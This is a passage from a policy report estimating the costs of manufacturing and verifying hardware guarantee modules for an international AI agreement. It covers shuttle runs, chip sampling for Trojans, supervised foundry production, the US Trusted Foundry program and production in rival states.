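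At 28 nm, a shuttle place for the large module costs $1.2–2.0 million, about as much as a whole mask set, so the parties would gain very little from sharing. A shuttle is more useful for the small module, or for testing one part of the large module, such as its network port, on a chip of a few square millimeters.

Prices seem to have risen. An older price list in UC Davis course material gives $3,850–4,700 per mm² for TSMC's 65 nm process, around half what CMC charges now, though the two lists come from different sellers.

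Muse's customers get 100 chips if the plant uses 300 mm wafers and 40 if it uses 200 mm wafers. They can order more in sets of the same size. There is no stated minimum for extra orders before the run starts, but afterwards any extra order must be for at least three sets and placed within six months. According to Europractice, X-FAB, a European foundry for older processes, includes 50 chips and sells at most 50 more.

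### Open shuttle services since 2025

The cheapest shuttles use the open 130 and 180 nm processes, but they have been less reliable. Efabless, which ran the best-known ones at SkyWater, closed in early 2025. The Amp Hour's *Building wafer.space with Tim Ansell* explains that a SkyWater run cost $200,000–300,000, and that Efabless divided each run into about 40 places and charged roughly $10,000 for each. Tiny Tapeout's *Efabless shuts down* reports that the company, a customer that combines many hobbyists' designs on a single chip, had one batch waiting for packaging and another still in SkyWater's plant. Chips from the first batch eventually arrived.

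Several replacements have started since then:

- **ChipFoundry** bought Efabless's technology, as ChipFoundry (2025) announced that September, and resumed SkyWater runs the same month. Tiny Tapeout notes that a run goes ahead only if customers fill at least half the places, and that ChipFoundry decides two months before the deadline.
- **Cadence**, a design software company, opened its own SkyWater shuttle and took designs until January 16, 2026, according to Design & Reuse.
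- **wafer.space**, based in Singapore, uses GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process. wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 3* offers 1,000 chips of 20 mm² for $7,000–8,000. The first run closed in late November 2025, and the company had the finished chips by April 19, 2026.
- **IHP** has scheduled open 130 nm runs for 2026. Europractice lists a price of €1,500 per mm², falling to €1,000 if customers together order more than 150 mm². IHP says processing takes six to eight months.

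MOSIS, the University of Southern California service that pioneered shared wafers in 1981, now offers customers a route from shuttle runs to full production at GlobalFoundries (James 2026, *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy*).

Some shuttles would exclude one of the parties to an agreement. NW-AI Hub (2026), an American research program, accepts only US organizations on its 28 nm shuttle and forbids them to send the chips abroad. Tiny Tapeout could ship the chips from one of its IHP runs only to the EU and Switzerland.

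A complete small module would not fit in wafer.space's largest slot, which has 13 mm² for circuits inside its standard ring of contacts. A simpler version might, since one customer's chip from the first run contained a processor that can run Linux. For under $10,000, the parties could make 1,000 chips whose full layout both sides know and practice taking them apart. That would test the inspection method before anyone spent millions on the real design.

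### Between a shuttle and a full mask set

A foundry can put several layers of one design on the same plate, which reduces the number of plates the customer needs but makes every wafer slower and more expensive to produce. An ordinary plate holds one layer and prints an area of about 26 × 33 mm, enough for 30 small modules. A plate with four layers prints only six modules per exposure, so the customer needs a quarter as many plates, but the plant has to make five times as many exposures per layer.

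Multi-layer masks, which cost less than a full set but slow wafer processing, suit small volumes. Europractice mentions them as a fallback when X-FAB cancels a run, but gives no price. If a multi-layer set at 28 nm cost $500,000, a third of the price of a full set, and the slower processing raised the price of wafers by half, a batch of 25 wafers would cost about $110,000. The parties would then pay about $610,000 for masks and wafers, or $61 a chip for a pilot of 10,000. With a full mask set, they would pay $1.575 million for the same batch, or about $158 a chip.

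The parties could also buy the full mask set but make a small engineering lot, perhaps a dozen wafers, before committing to production. The plant can hold some of those wafers before adding the wiring. If tests on the rest reveal a mistake that new wiring can fix, the plant finishes the held wafers with a few replacement masks, which saves weeks as well as money.

The parties could also use a private shuttle, in which one mask set holds several versions of the module. Each party could then test its preferred design, and they would share the cost.

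### The break-even volume

A customer should switch from shuttle runs to its own mask set at the volume where the savings per chip have paid for the masks:

break-even volume = extra fixed cost ÷ (shuttle cost per chip − production cost per chip)

For the small module at TSMC's 28 nm process, a shuttle place costs $495,000. If it comes with 100 chips, as Muse's do, each chip costs $4,950. In production, a working die costs $1.15. Packaging costs about the same either way, so it cancels out. With a $1.5 million mask set:

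1,500,000 ÷ (4,950 − 1.15) ≈ 303 chips

If the parties need more than about three sets of shuttle chips, buying masks is cheaper.

| Process | Shuttle cost per chip | Mask set | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm (TSMC) | $2,081 | $0.5 million | 240 |
| 28 nm (TSMC) | $4,950 | $1.5 million | 300 |
| 12 nm (GlobalFoundries) | $7,490 | $4 million | 530 |

(These are estimates for the small module, using CMC's prices and 100 chips per place.)

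At 28 nm, the volume at which a dedicated mask set becomes cheaper than shuttle runs could be from 200 chips, with TSMC's shuttle price and a $1 million mask set, to 1,000 chips, with GlobalFoundries' shuttle price and a $3 million mask set. The wafer price hardly affects this volume. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* assumes $4,500 a wafer instead of $3,000, which would raise the die cost to $1.71 but leave the break-even volume unchanged.

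This calculation assumes that the parties buy a new place for every 100 chips. Extra copies from the same run are much cheaper because the masks already exist. Each exposure prints one copy of the customer's design, and a 300 mm wafer has room for about 70 complete exposures. At $3,000 a wafer, that is about $43 a copy. Published prices for extra chips on older processes are in the same range. X-FAB charges €25, and Efabless offered 1,000 packaged chips at $20 each in 2021, according to Business Wire.

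At an assumed $50 a copy, the extra fixed cost is the mask set minus the shuttle place:

(1,500,000 − 495,000) ÷ (50 − 1.15) ≈ 20,600 chips

The same calculation at 65 nm, with $30 a copy, gives about 10,000 chips. So if a broker would supply that many from one run, a shuttle could be a reasonable way to make a pilot batch. The same batch at 28 nm would cost about $990,000, which is less than a full mask set but more than the estimate for multi-layer masks.

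Inspection gives the parties a reason to buy their own masks sooner. They would need to cut open 3,000 chips to reliably catch a flaw present in one in a thousand, and a standard set of 100 shuttle chips would reliably reveal only a flaw present in about 3% of chips. A production batch of 25 wafers would leave enough spare dies to cut open 3,000 at negligible cost.

### Fixed costs at the three volumes

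A full mask set adds a lot to the cost of each module in a pilot run, but almost nothing at fleet scale. The table shows the one-time costs divided by one year's production.

| One-time cost per module | 10,000 a year | 1 million a year | 20 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask set only ($1.5 million) | $150 | $1.50 | $0.08 |
| Everything, small module, 28 nm ($15.5 million) | $1,550 | $15.50 | $0.78 |
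| Everything, large module, 28 nm ($42.5 million) | $4,250 | $42.50 | $2.13 |
| Everything, large module, 16/12 nm ($55.5 million) | $5,550 | $55.50 | $2.78 |

If the design stayed in production for four years, each figure would fall to a quarter, but a pilot of 10,000 small modules a year would still have almost $390 of fixed costs per module. The mask set is only a tenth of that, so a shuttle or multi-layer masks can save at most about $1.5 million of the $15.5 million. The cheapest way to run a pilot is therefore to adapt an existing certified chip, if one is good enough.

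At 20 million modules a year, moving the large module from 28 to 16/12 nm would add about $2 of silicon to each one but only 65 cents of fixed cost. The higher mask price is therefore a weak reason to avoid the finer node when supplying a full fleet.

### Why shuttles cannot supply a fleet

A hundred chips from each of the eight TSMC 28 nm runs in 2026 would give the parties 800 modules. TSMC says it launches up to ten shuttles a month across all its processes, from 0.5 micrometers down to 2 nm. Even if the parties took a place on every shuttle, they would get only about 12,000 chips a year, and they would need a separate design for each process.

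Ordering extra copies from a shuttle run is not a practical way to make modules in volume. At 70 copies a wafer, 20 million small modules a year would take about 286,000 wafers, compared with 7,600 if the wafers held only modules. The shuttle wafers would take up three quarters of the capacity of UMC's plant in Xiamen, at almost 24,000 a month, and the wafers alone would cost about $860 million a year. About 97% of the area on each wafer would hold other customers' chips, in larger numbers than they had ordered, and the plant would have to destroy the surplus.

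The parties could avoid the waste by buying every place on the shuttle's mask set. They would then own a full mask set with 30 copies of the module, but would have paid more than if they had ordered one directly.

Shuttle chips are also a poor test of the finished product. Because the plant makes new masks for production, inspecting a shuttle chip cannot show that the production masks match the agreed design. Qualification normally requires chips from three separate production lots, and a shuttle run usually provides only one. The parties would therefore have to repeat the inspection and the reliability tests on the first production lots.

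## Reserved runs, dedicated lines and supervision

Once the parties own a mask set, they have to decide where to run it and how far to separate their wafers from other customers'. They could place an ordinary order with a foundry, send inspectors to watch their batches in a shared plant, reserve a set of machines, or build a plant that makes nothing else. Each option lets inspectors watch more of the process than the one before. At 20 million modules a year, inspectors in a shared plant would add $1–2 to the cost of each module, while a new plant would add $35–40. At 1 million a year, inspectors would add about $5 and a new plant about $800.

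### An ordinary foundry order

In an ordinary order, the parties send their layout to a foundry and pay the silicon cost estimated earlier, about $1.15 for a small module or $5.20 for a large one. Production can start as soon as the design is ready and the foundry has room.

To persuade a foundry to hold capacity, the parties could offer a take-or-pay contract, in which they pay for an agreed number of wafers whether or not they use them. For 20 million modules a year at $3,000 a wafer, they could lose at most about $23 million a year with the small design and $104 million with the large one.

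Nobody from either side enters the plant, so inspectors can examine only the finished chips. They could measure each chip's power use or timing and look for anything unusual. However, according to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), such tests cannot detect Trojans more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the design. In a chip with 100 million transistors, they would miss a Trojan of a few thousand transistors. The parties would therefore have to take some chips apart.

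### Destructive sampling

Inspectors choose chips at random, strip them down, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the agreed layout. If a share p of all the chips is altered and the inspectors examine n of them, the chance that they pick no altered chip is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the sample they need for 95% confidence:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

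For p = 0.1%, the required sample is 2,995 chips, which was rounded to about 3,000 earlier. Only a very small run needs fewer. For example, a sample of about 2,600 is enough for a batch of 10,000 with 10 altered chips.

But 0.1% of 20 million is 20,000 modules, more than enough to cover the 16,384 GPUs on which Meta trained Llama 3. Parties that worry about a single secret cluster should set the limit as a number of chips rather than a percentage. The required sample size then grows with production volume.

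The best public test of how well microscopy detects changes to a chip is reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2022). One team made small changes to the layouts of four chips, at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, to imitate Trojans. Another team compared the layouts with microscope images of the real chips. According to All About Circuits, the second team found 37 of the 40 changes without knowing what to look for or where.

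The team also raised about 500 false alarms across the three older chips. At five minutes each, checking them would take an inspector about 14 hours per chip. Many alarms would probably recur in the same place on every copy, so later copies should take less time to check.

According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the missed changes were on the smallest chips, and the researchers hope that machine learning will catch them. Until then, a larger sample doesn't solve the problem, because a method that can't see a change in one chip won't see it in the next 3,000 either. That is a reason to make the small module at 65 nm rather than 28 nm. Altered impurities are even harder to detect. *Two Countermeasures* describes finding them by microscope as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, especially for large designs on advanced processes.

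Laboratories do not appear to publish a price per chip for this imaging, so this is an estimate. Photographing a 25 mm² chip at 10 nanometers per pixel takes 250 billion pixels, or about 7 hours on a microscope that records 10 million pixels a second. At an assumed $200 an hour for the machine and its operator, plus $600 to prepare the chip, imaging one layer in detail costs about $2,000. A 100 mm² chip would cost about $6,200.

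A full inspection would include the wiring. *Two Countermeasures* cites a finding that good images of the contact layer, which joins the transistors to the lowest wires, cost 16 times as much as good images of a wiring layer. At that ratio, imaging ten wiring layers would add only about $900, but the labor of stripping them one by one might bring the total to $5,000.

| Share of chips altered | Chips to examine | Altered chips in a run of 20 million | Cost at $2,000 a chip |
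|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 200,000 | $0.6 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20,000 | $6 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,000 | $60 million |

(These are estimates for the small module, with one detailed layer per chip and no allowance for false alarms.)

Examining a sample of 3,000 chips would take three microscopes a year. It would add 30 cents to the cost of each module at 20 million modules a year, and $6 at 1 million. Each side would probably want to examine its own sample in its own laboratory, which would double the cost. For a pilot of 10,000 modules, a sample of 2,600 would cost over $500 per module, so the parties might settle for 300 chips and a 1% limit, at $60 per module.

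Baker and colleagues suggest ways to get results sooner. Inspectors could strip several copies of the chip, each to a different layer, and photograph all the layers at once. This would cost more because it takes more microscopes and destroys more chips. Inspectors could also scan only the most sensitive part, such as the block that holds the keys.

Inspectors can improve on random sampling if they know how the chips were made. An ordinary mask prints 30 small modules at a time, so tampering with the mask set changes at least one module in 30, and a random sample of 89 chips would include an altered one with 95% confidence. Using a substitute mask on a single wafer would change about 2,600 chips, or 0.013% of a 20-million run. Catching that with the same confidence would take a random sample of about 23,000 chips. Examining one chip from each of the 7,600 wafers would catch it for certain,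 provided that the whole wafer is affected and that inspectors can trace each chip to its wafer.

Swapped dies are the hardest case because a saboteur in the packaging plant can swap only as many as needed. Watching the packaging would be cheaper than sampling enough chips to find a few hundred fakes.

### Supervised batches in a shared plant

Inspectors in a foundry could follow the modules' wafers from the day the masks arrive. They could compare the masks with the agreed layout and keep them in a cabinet that both sides have sealed. They could check each box of wafers as it enters and leaves a machine, and read the settings for every implant. After an implant, they could pull a random wafer and have a laboratory measure the impurities, which microscopes detect poorly. They would also have to count scrapped wafers, because someone could build counterfeit modules from missing chips.

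This still leaves gaps. Most of the work happens inside closed machines whose software the plant controls. The same machines also process wafers for other customers, who will not want foreign inspectors to see their designs. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear arms control the host's representatives accompany inspectors at all times, and a foundry would surely insist on the same.

Supervision would cost about $15 million a year, or 75 cents per module at 20 million modules a year. This assumes that one inspector from each side and one escort from the plant are on duty around the clock in each of five places: the mask store, the wafer store, the printing and implant area, the test and scrap area, and a camera room. Keeping one person on duty all year costs $876,000 at $100 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for installation inspectors, so keeping 15 on duty costs about $13 million.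 The estimate also includes $2 million a year for cameras, seals and records.

Smaller orders do not need inspectors all year. The plant could process a year's supply of 1 million modules, large or small, in one campaign of about 13 weeks. Supervising that campaign would cost about $5 million, or $5 per module. The same supervision for a pilot run of 10,000 modules would cost $500 per module.

The plant would also charge for the disruption. If it added 25% to the price of each wafer, the small module would cost 29 cents more and the large one $1.30 more.

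Setting this up might take a year, mostly to agree on rules and install equipment, though the parties could do much of that while engineers finish the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that engineers could design and test one version of the guarantee processor in less than two years. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. That applies well here, because inspectors can start work before anyone has perfected the inspection of finished chips.

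### What the United States has paid for trusted chips

The closest precedent is the US government's Trusted Foundry program. The Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) started it in 2004 to get small numbers of advanced chips that no adversary had corrupted. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak, 2015), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, describes the program's first decade. IBM was the only US-based company that could make what the agencies needed, so the NSA gave it a contract without competition.

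SLDinfo's *DoD, NSA and Dependency on Foreign Microelectronics* (2016) puts the initial value of the take-or-pay contract at more than $600 million over ten years, for small runs from plants in New York and Vermont. Department of Defense budget papers show that the NSA matched the department's funding and that the government paid to maintain equipment in both plants.

Successive budget papers give the department's own share. *Trusted Foundry* (2008) covers 2007–08 and *Trusted Foundry* (2011) covers 2010–11, both from the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The program then moved to the Defense Logistics Agency, whose *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support* (2014) covers 2013–14. The later figures come from two editions of the Department of Defense's *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support*.

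| Fiscal years | Trusted Foundry budget line ($ millions a year) |
|---|---|
| 2007–08 | 41, then 43 |
| 2010–11 | 53, then 36 |
| 2013–14 | 33, then 35 |
| 2016–17 | 49, then 53 |
| 2018–19 | 129, then 121 |

The Department of Defense planned to spend $98–111 million a year from 2021 to 2024. There appears to be no public count of the chips this money bought, so the price per chip is unknown. If the NSA was still matching the funding in 2008, the two agencies together paid about $86 million that year. That would be $4.30 per module if spread over 20 million modules.

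According to Mak, the department began expanding the program in 2006 by accrediting other companies after checking their people and premises. By August 2014 there were 63 accredited companies besides IBM, 15 of them with their own fabrication plants. Defense contractors hardly used them, mainly because the companies lacked IBM's advanced processes.

IBM sold its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company, in July 2015. The government's auditors found no near-term alternative. The government's strategy had addressed sabotage and leaks but not dependence on one supplier.

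Since then the government has paid separately for chips and for security. GlobalFoundries makes the chips under a 2023 contract, which it describes as the third 10-year contract of its kind. Shen, in *GF secures US$3.1 billion, 10-year contract from US government*, reports an initial award of only $17.3 million. Orders seem to be far below the contract's $3.1 billion ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ072723D0003-HQ072726FE051* (2026) lists a one-year order worth up to $26.5 million, and ten years at that rate would use less than a tenth of the ceiling.

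IBM provides the security, although it no longer owns the plants. In 2019 it won a contract worth up to $275 million to set up trusted production in what Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IBM to provide trusted and secure integrated circuit manufacturing to U.S. military* calls an "open" commercial environment. The successor contract is worth up to $576 million over ten years. GovCon Wire's *DMEA Eyes Trusted Foundry Access III Security Task Order Award to IBM* (2023) lists surveillance, control of infrastructure maintenance, program management, engineering services and software licenses among the services. Washington Technology's *IBM awarded $576M DOD chip manufacturing contract* (2024) names four locations, three in the United States and one in Canada.

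IBM's contract provides the best public price for supervising chip production in a commercial plant. At $57.6 million a year, supervision would add $2.90 to the cost of each module if 20 million are made a year, and $58 if 1 million are. The annual figure is almost four times the $15 million estimated above for inspectors. That is to be expected, because IBM's contract covers several sites and many designs, and the government may never spend the full amount.

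The program shows that a commercial plant can run secure and ordinary production side by side. GlobalFoundries offers customers several levels of security, from its standard protections to the Pentagon's highest accreditation, and its *From Fab to the Field* lists Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont, as its accredited plants. But accreditation depends on security clearances that one government gives to its own citizens, and an agreement between rivals would have to convince a government that trusts neither the workers nor the state that cleared them. Military & Aerospace Electronics says IBM's newer contract calls for an "evidence based trusted enclave." That sounds closer to what the parties would need, since inspectors from any country can check a record.

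The budget for such work has also grown well beyond the Trusted Foundry. The Defense Logistics Agency's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2025) requests $135 million for 2026 for the whole agency, which now runs the program. HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics* lists a separate request of $512 million for modernizing and securing the department's chip supply, and HigherGov's *Microelectronics Secure Enclave* lists $105 million for advanced chips. This spending brings limited influence, because defense makes up less than 0.1% of the world chip market. Whoever orders the modules would be a similarly small customer.

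### A reserved set of machines

The parties could pay a foundry to set aside machines in an existing plant for making the modules. No other customer's wafers would pass through these machines. Inspectors could seal them when idle, approve every software update and keep a full record of repairs. The line would still share its building, its gas and water supplies and many of its technicians with the rest of the plant.

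A dedicated line would be expensive mainly because making a wafer takes dozens of kinds of machine, and the modules would keep few of them busy. If the 28 nm process needs 45 exposures per wafer and a printing machine handles 200 wafers an hour, 80% of the time, the large module's 2,900 wafers a month would occupy about one printing machine and the small module's 630 about a quarter of one. The parties would still have to buy at least one machine of every type, and preferably two, so that a single breakdown would not stop production.

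A recent expansion gives a sense of the price. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries breaks ground on €1.1bn Dresden expansion* (2026) reports that the project will add more than 110,000 wafers a year to a plant that will then make over a million. The added capacity is about three times what the large module needs, and it costs about €10,000 for each yearly wafer. In proportion, the large module would need about €345 million of machines and the small one €76 million. Because only whole machines can be bought, a complete reserved set would cost more than its proportional share, and $1 billion is a reasonable assumption.

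Writing that off over five years costs $200 million a year, and staff, maintenance, materials and energy might add $90 million. The total of $290 million a year comes to $14.50 per module at 20 million modules a year, or $290 per module at 1 million. This cost replaces the price the foundry would have charged for the wafers.

Ordering and installing the machines would probably take one to two years if the plant has space, and longer if it has to build a new hall. A reservation also depends on the host government's willingness to respect it. European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC), a joint venture of TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, has promised to obey priority orders for crisis-relevant products at its new plant in Dresden. This is one of the conditions of its subsidy, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC*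 (2024). The modules could therefore lose their reserved place in production during a crisis, when verification matters most.

### A new plant

If the parties built their own plant, they could supervise everything from its construction to the hiring of staff. Inspectors could examine each machine on delivery, before either side had a chance to tamper with it. The parties would still depend on outside companies for silicon, chemicals, spare parts and software, and on the machine makers' engineers for repairs.

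ESMC's plant is the best guide to the cost of a modern plant. It will make 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm chips, which suits both module designs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's joint European venture, ESMC, breaks ground on German fab* gives a total investment of more than €10 billion for 40,000 wafers a month. That is over €20,000 per wafer of yearly capacity, about twice the price of expanding the GlobalFoundries plant in the same city, where most of the site already exists. At full volume, the large module would use 7% of ESMC's capacity and the small one less than 2%.

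A smaller plant costs less, but not proportionally less. Chemical engineers use a rule of thumb that doubling a factory's capacity raises its cost by about half. ESMC's plant costs about $11.5 billion at $1.15 to the euro. By this rule, a plant that makes 5,000 wafers a month would cost $3.3 billion, and it would leave some room above the 2,900 needed for the large module. The rule may not carry over exactly to chip plants, but it supports an assumption of $3 billion.

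Spread over five years, $3 billion comes to $600 million a year, or $30 per module at 20 million modules a year and $600 at 1 million. Interest at 6% would add about $4.50 per module at the higher volume. Chip plants often run for decades, but this estimate uses five years because the parties could not count on an agreement lasting longer, and nobody else would pay much for a plant that foreign inspectors had occupied.

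**Running costs.** NXP's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* projects about 2,000 jobs at the Dresden plant. A plant with an eighth of the capacity would need far more than an eighth of the staff, because every group of machines needs people on every shift. Assuming 600 employees at $120,000 each, maintenance at 3% of the purchase price, and $40 million for materials and energy, the plant would cost about $200 million a year to run. That adds $10 per module at 20 million modules a year and $200 at 1 million.

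A supervision team twice as large as the one for a shared plant would cost about $26 million a year ($1.30 per module), which is small compared with the cost of the plant.

The plant would also have more defects at first than an established one. Engineers reduce defects by studying many wafers, but at 1 million large modules a year, the plant would process only about 144 wafers a month, or 3% of its capacity, so its defect rate would fall very slowly.

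**Time.** ESMC broke ground in August 2024. MyBusinessFuture reports that the shell was finished at the end of 2025, that machines would arrive from the second half of 2026, and that production should start by the end of 2027, more than three years after construction began. The Commission expects full capacity only by 2029. If Scher and Thiergart are right about the design time, the plant would delay the modules by at least a year. Meanwhile, the parties could stockpile modules from supervised batches, but they would then have to trust the modules that the plant was meant to replace.

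ESMC also received €5 billion of German aid, about half its cost, and the Commission accepted that the companies would not have invested without the aid. If a plant with 14 times the large module's volume and three major chip companies as partners needs that much aid, no private company would build a dedicated plant at its own expense.

### Buying an older plant

Older plants that use 200 mm wafers cost far less. In 2019 the Taiwanese foundry Vanguard agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $236 million for one in Singapore that could make about 35,000 wafers a month. Such a plant might cost more today, since mature capacity has become scarce.

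Most 200 mm plants can't produce chips at nodes finer than about 90 to 130 nm, which rules out the large module. The small module would grow to about 100 mm² at 130 nm, and a 200 mm wafer would yield about 244 good ones. Making twenty million small modules a year would take 6,800 wafers a month, a fifth of the Singapore plant's capacity.

If the plant cost $300 million including a refit, the capital cost would be only $60 million a year, and running costs would be perhaps $130 million. The machines would already have had decades of repairs and modifications, so inspectors could not watch the plant from the beginning as they could a new one. But the plant could use one of the open 130 nm processes, whose large features would be easier to check under a microscope. Even with the bigger die, an image at 30 nanometers per pixel would take about 3 hours instead of 7.

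| Arrangement (estimates) | Capital | Yearly cost | Per module at 20 million | Per module at 1 million | Per module at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand 200 mm plant, small module only | $0.3 billion | $190 million | $9.50 | $190 | $19,000 |
| Reserved machines in an existing plant | $1 billion | $290 million | $14.50 | $290 | $29,000 |
| New plant | $3 billion | $800 million | $40 | $800 | $80,000 |

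(Capital is written off over five years without interest. The costs include wafers but not inspectors, packaging, testing or anything after that. Materials would cost slightly less at the lower volumes.)

### Selling the spare capacity

A plant owner with spare capacity would normally look for other customers. Making 20 million large modules a year would leave about 25,500 wafers of the 5,000-wafer plant's yearly capacity unused. Selling those wafers at $3,000 each, with extra costs of $1,000 each, would net $51 million, or $2.55 per module against a cost of $40. At 1 million modules a year, the plant could sell nearly all its capacity and recover $117 of the $800 cost of each module.

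The return is poor because a small plant has to sell at prices set by much larger ones. A plant the size of ESMC's could recover most of its cost, and the large module's 7% share of the capital would be about $8 per module. But 93% of its wafers would be for other companies, whose masks, engineers and secrets would be on site. The parties can already get supervised batches in a shared plant like that without building one.

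The parties could sell only to customers who let both sides inspect their designs, and run those orders in separate weeks. Few companies would agree to these terms when ordinary foundries don't require them, and a discount large enough to attract customers would reduce the $2.55. At 20 million modules a year, keeping the plant exclusive therefore costs little more than opening it to other customers, so a plant that the parties build for exclusivity should probably stay exclusive.

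## Making the modules in rival states

Any plant stands on one state's territory, and that state could close it in a crisis however many foreign inspectors are inside. Each party may therefore want to make modules at home. At 20 million modules a year, a supervised plant in a second state would add about $1 to the cost of each module. If each party also insisted on attaching its own module to every accelerator, the second module would add $20–40 per accelerator for the small design and $115–155 for the large one. (The lower figure in each range assumes that technicians install both modules in one visit.)

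### Three forms of duplicated production

**Shared design.** The parties agree on one module, and a plant in each state makes it. Engineers design the logic once, but each plant needs its own masks, qualification tests and inspectors. Each plant also needs its own machines if the parties want dedicated lines. The total number of modules stays the same. The main benefit is that neither state can cut off the other's supply.

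The parties would have to mix the output of the two plants. Otherwise each state would fill its data centers with modules from its own plant, where the other side most fears tampering. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the FlexHEG report, proposes sending chips from each production line to randomly chosen testing facilities and giving each customer a random collection of devices, so that nobody could steer a batch of altered chips to a particular data center. It also proposes having someone other than the manufacturer test the chips, and locking the plant's machines to the agreed design unless an international representative approves a change.

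**Paired modules.** Each state designs and makes its own module, and technicians attach one from each state at every monitoring point. In Aarne and Petrie's version, all data passes through two chips that follow the same specification, and the device locks down if their outputs differ. A third country could trust the pair as long as it believed the two makers were not colluding. Pairing doubles the number of modules and nearly every cost.

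Pairing also makes the accelerator less reliable. If 5% of modules fail in a year and the failure of either module in a pair stops the accelerator, almost 10% of accelerators will stop at least once. Petrie and Aarne warn that adding processors from several manufacturers may make sabotage easier, since a single corrupted processor could interfere with the accelerator.

Rival states could exchange modules, with each state making the devices that go into the other's data centers. Aarne and Petrie consider this promising for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because a state has good reason to make the enclosure around its rival's accelerators strong. They think it would not work for the guarantee processor, because a state could hide a flaw in the processor and later use it to restrict its rival's accelerators. Exchanging modules doubles the design work but not the number of modules.

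| Cost | Shared design | Paired modules | Exchanged modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic design | Once | Twice | Twice |
| Layout | Twice if the plants' processes differ | Twice | Twice |
| Masks and qualification | Twice | Twice | Twice |
| Dedicated lines, if any | Twice | Twice | Twice |
| Modules per monitoring point | One | Two | One |

Exchange would also divide production unevenly. Suppose 15% of the world's accelerators are in China, and China uses American-made modules while all other countries use Chinese-made ones. Of 20 million modules a year, Chinese plants would make 17 million and American plants 3 million. Spread over three years, the $42.5 million fixed cost of a large module would come to 83 cents for each Chinese-made module and $4.70 for each American-made one. The politics would matter more than this cost difference, because most American data centers would contain a Chinese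 device.

A cheaper kind of pairing puts one chip from each state on the same circuit board. The second chip, including packaging, testing and key loading, costs about $2 for the small design and $15 for the large one. The two sides would still need to trust the board, the enclosure and the comparator that checks the chips' outputs against each other. A circuit board is much easier to inspect than a chip. The comparator is itself a chip, though it could be a very simple one.

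### Moving a design to another foundry

A shared design is easiest to duplicate if both plants use the same manufacturing process. If they don't, engineers can reuse the description of what the circuit does almost unchanged, but they have to adapt the layout, because it is specific to one foundry's transistors, rules for wire widths and spacing, and library of standard gates.

The engineers would translate the logic into gates from the new foundry's library, arrange and connect those gates, and check that signals still arrive on time at every permitted temperature and voltage. They would also replace the blocks that depend on the physical properties of the manufacturing process, which in a security chip include the memory, clock circuit, permanent key storage and tamper sensors. The random number generator needs particular care because it relies on electrical noise, which varies between processes,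 and a weak generator would make the chip's keys easier to guess.

The large module's fast network ports are the hardest part to move from one foundry to another. A firm that licenses a port design for one foundry may have no version for another, and export rules may prevent it from supplying a Chinese plant. The parties might then have to commission a new design, which would cost more than the license fee given below.

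| One-time cost at 28 nm (estimates, $ millions) | Small, first foundry | Small, second foundry | Large, first foundry | Large, second foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, verification and firmware | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 8 |
| Design software | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Licensed blocks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mask set | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Security certification | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Qualification and test equipment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
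| One redesign with another mask set | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | **15.5** | **9** | **42.5** | **22** |

(The second-foundry columns assume that a third of the engineering and half of the software and certification costs recur.)

Moving the design therefore costs a little over half as much as creating it. A shuttle run on the new process would cost about $300,000–500,000 for the small module and would let the engineers test the replaced blocks before they buy masks. The move might take a year, including about three months for the plant to make the first chips, but it can overlap with production at the first foundry.

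The parties could avoid most of this if one foundry ran the same process in both places. They would then pay only for a second mask set and another round of qualification, about $2 million for the small module. UMC makes 28 nm chips in Taiwan, Singapore and Xiamen, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, Japan and Nanjing. No foundry appears to make 28 nm chips in both China and the United States, so the American side would have to accept a plant in an allied country. It would also have to accept that one company's engineers control both plants.

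Having two versions of the chip also complicates inspection, because inspectors need a reference layout for each foundry and have to work through each version's false alarms. They don't need to cut open twice as many chips, because one random sample of 3,000 can cover the combined output of both plants.

### What a second design adds to each module

Suppose the parties choose exchanged modules and each side designs its own large module. The second design costs $42.5 million. Another $2.5 million, an assumption, pays for tests that both designs work with the same servers and produce records in the same format. The extra fixed cost is $45 million. If the two designs together stay in production for three years at 20 million modules a year,

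$45 million ÷ 60 million modules = $0.75 per module

That is about 0.5% of the $155 cost of a large module. Doubling or halving the design cost would change the cost per module by less than a dollar. At 1 million modules a year, the same $45 million adds $15 to each module, and at 10,000 a year it adds $1,500.

Moving a shared design to a second foundry is cheaper, at 15 cents per small module and 37 cents per large one when spread over the same 60 million modules. Supervising the second plant costs more than the move, at 75 cents per module for as long as production lasts. If each state wanted a dedicated plant instead of supervised batches, the second plant would add close to $40 per module.

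If modules are paired, two designs spread over 120 million modules still add 75 cents per accelerator, but each accelerator also needs a second module. Per accelerator, a second large module alone costs at least 150 times as much as the second design.

### Who could make the modules

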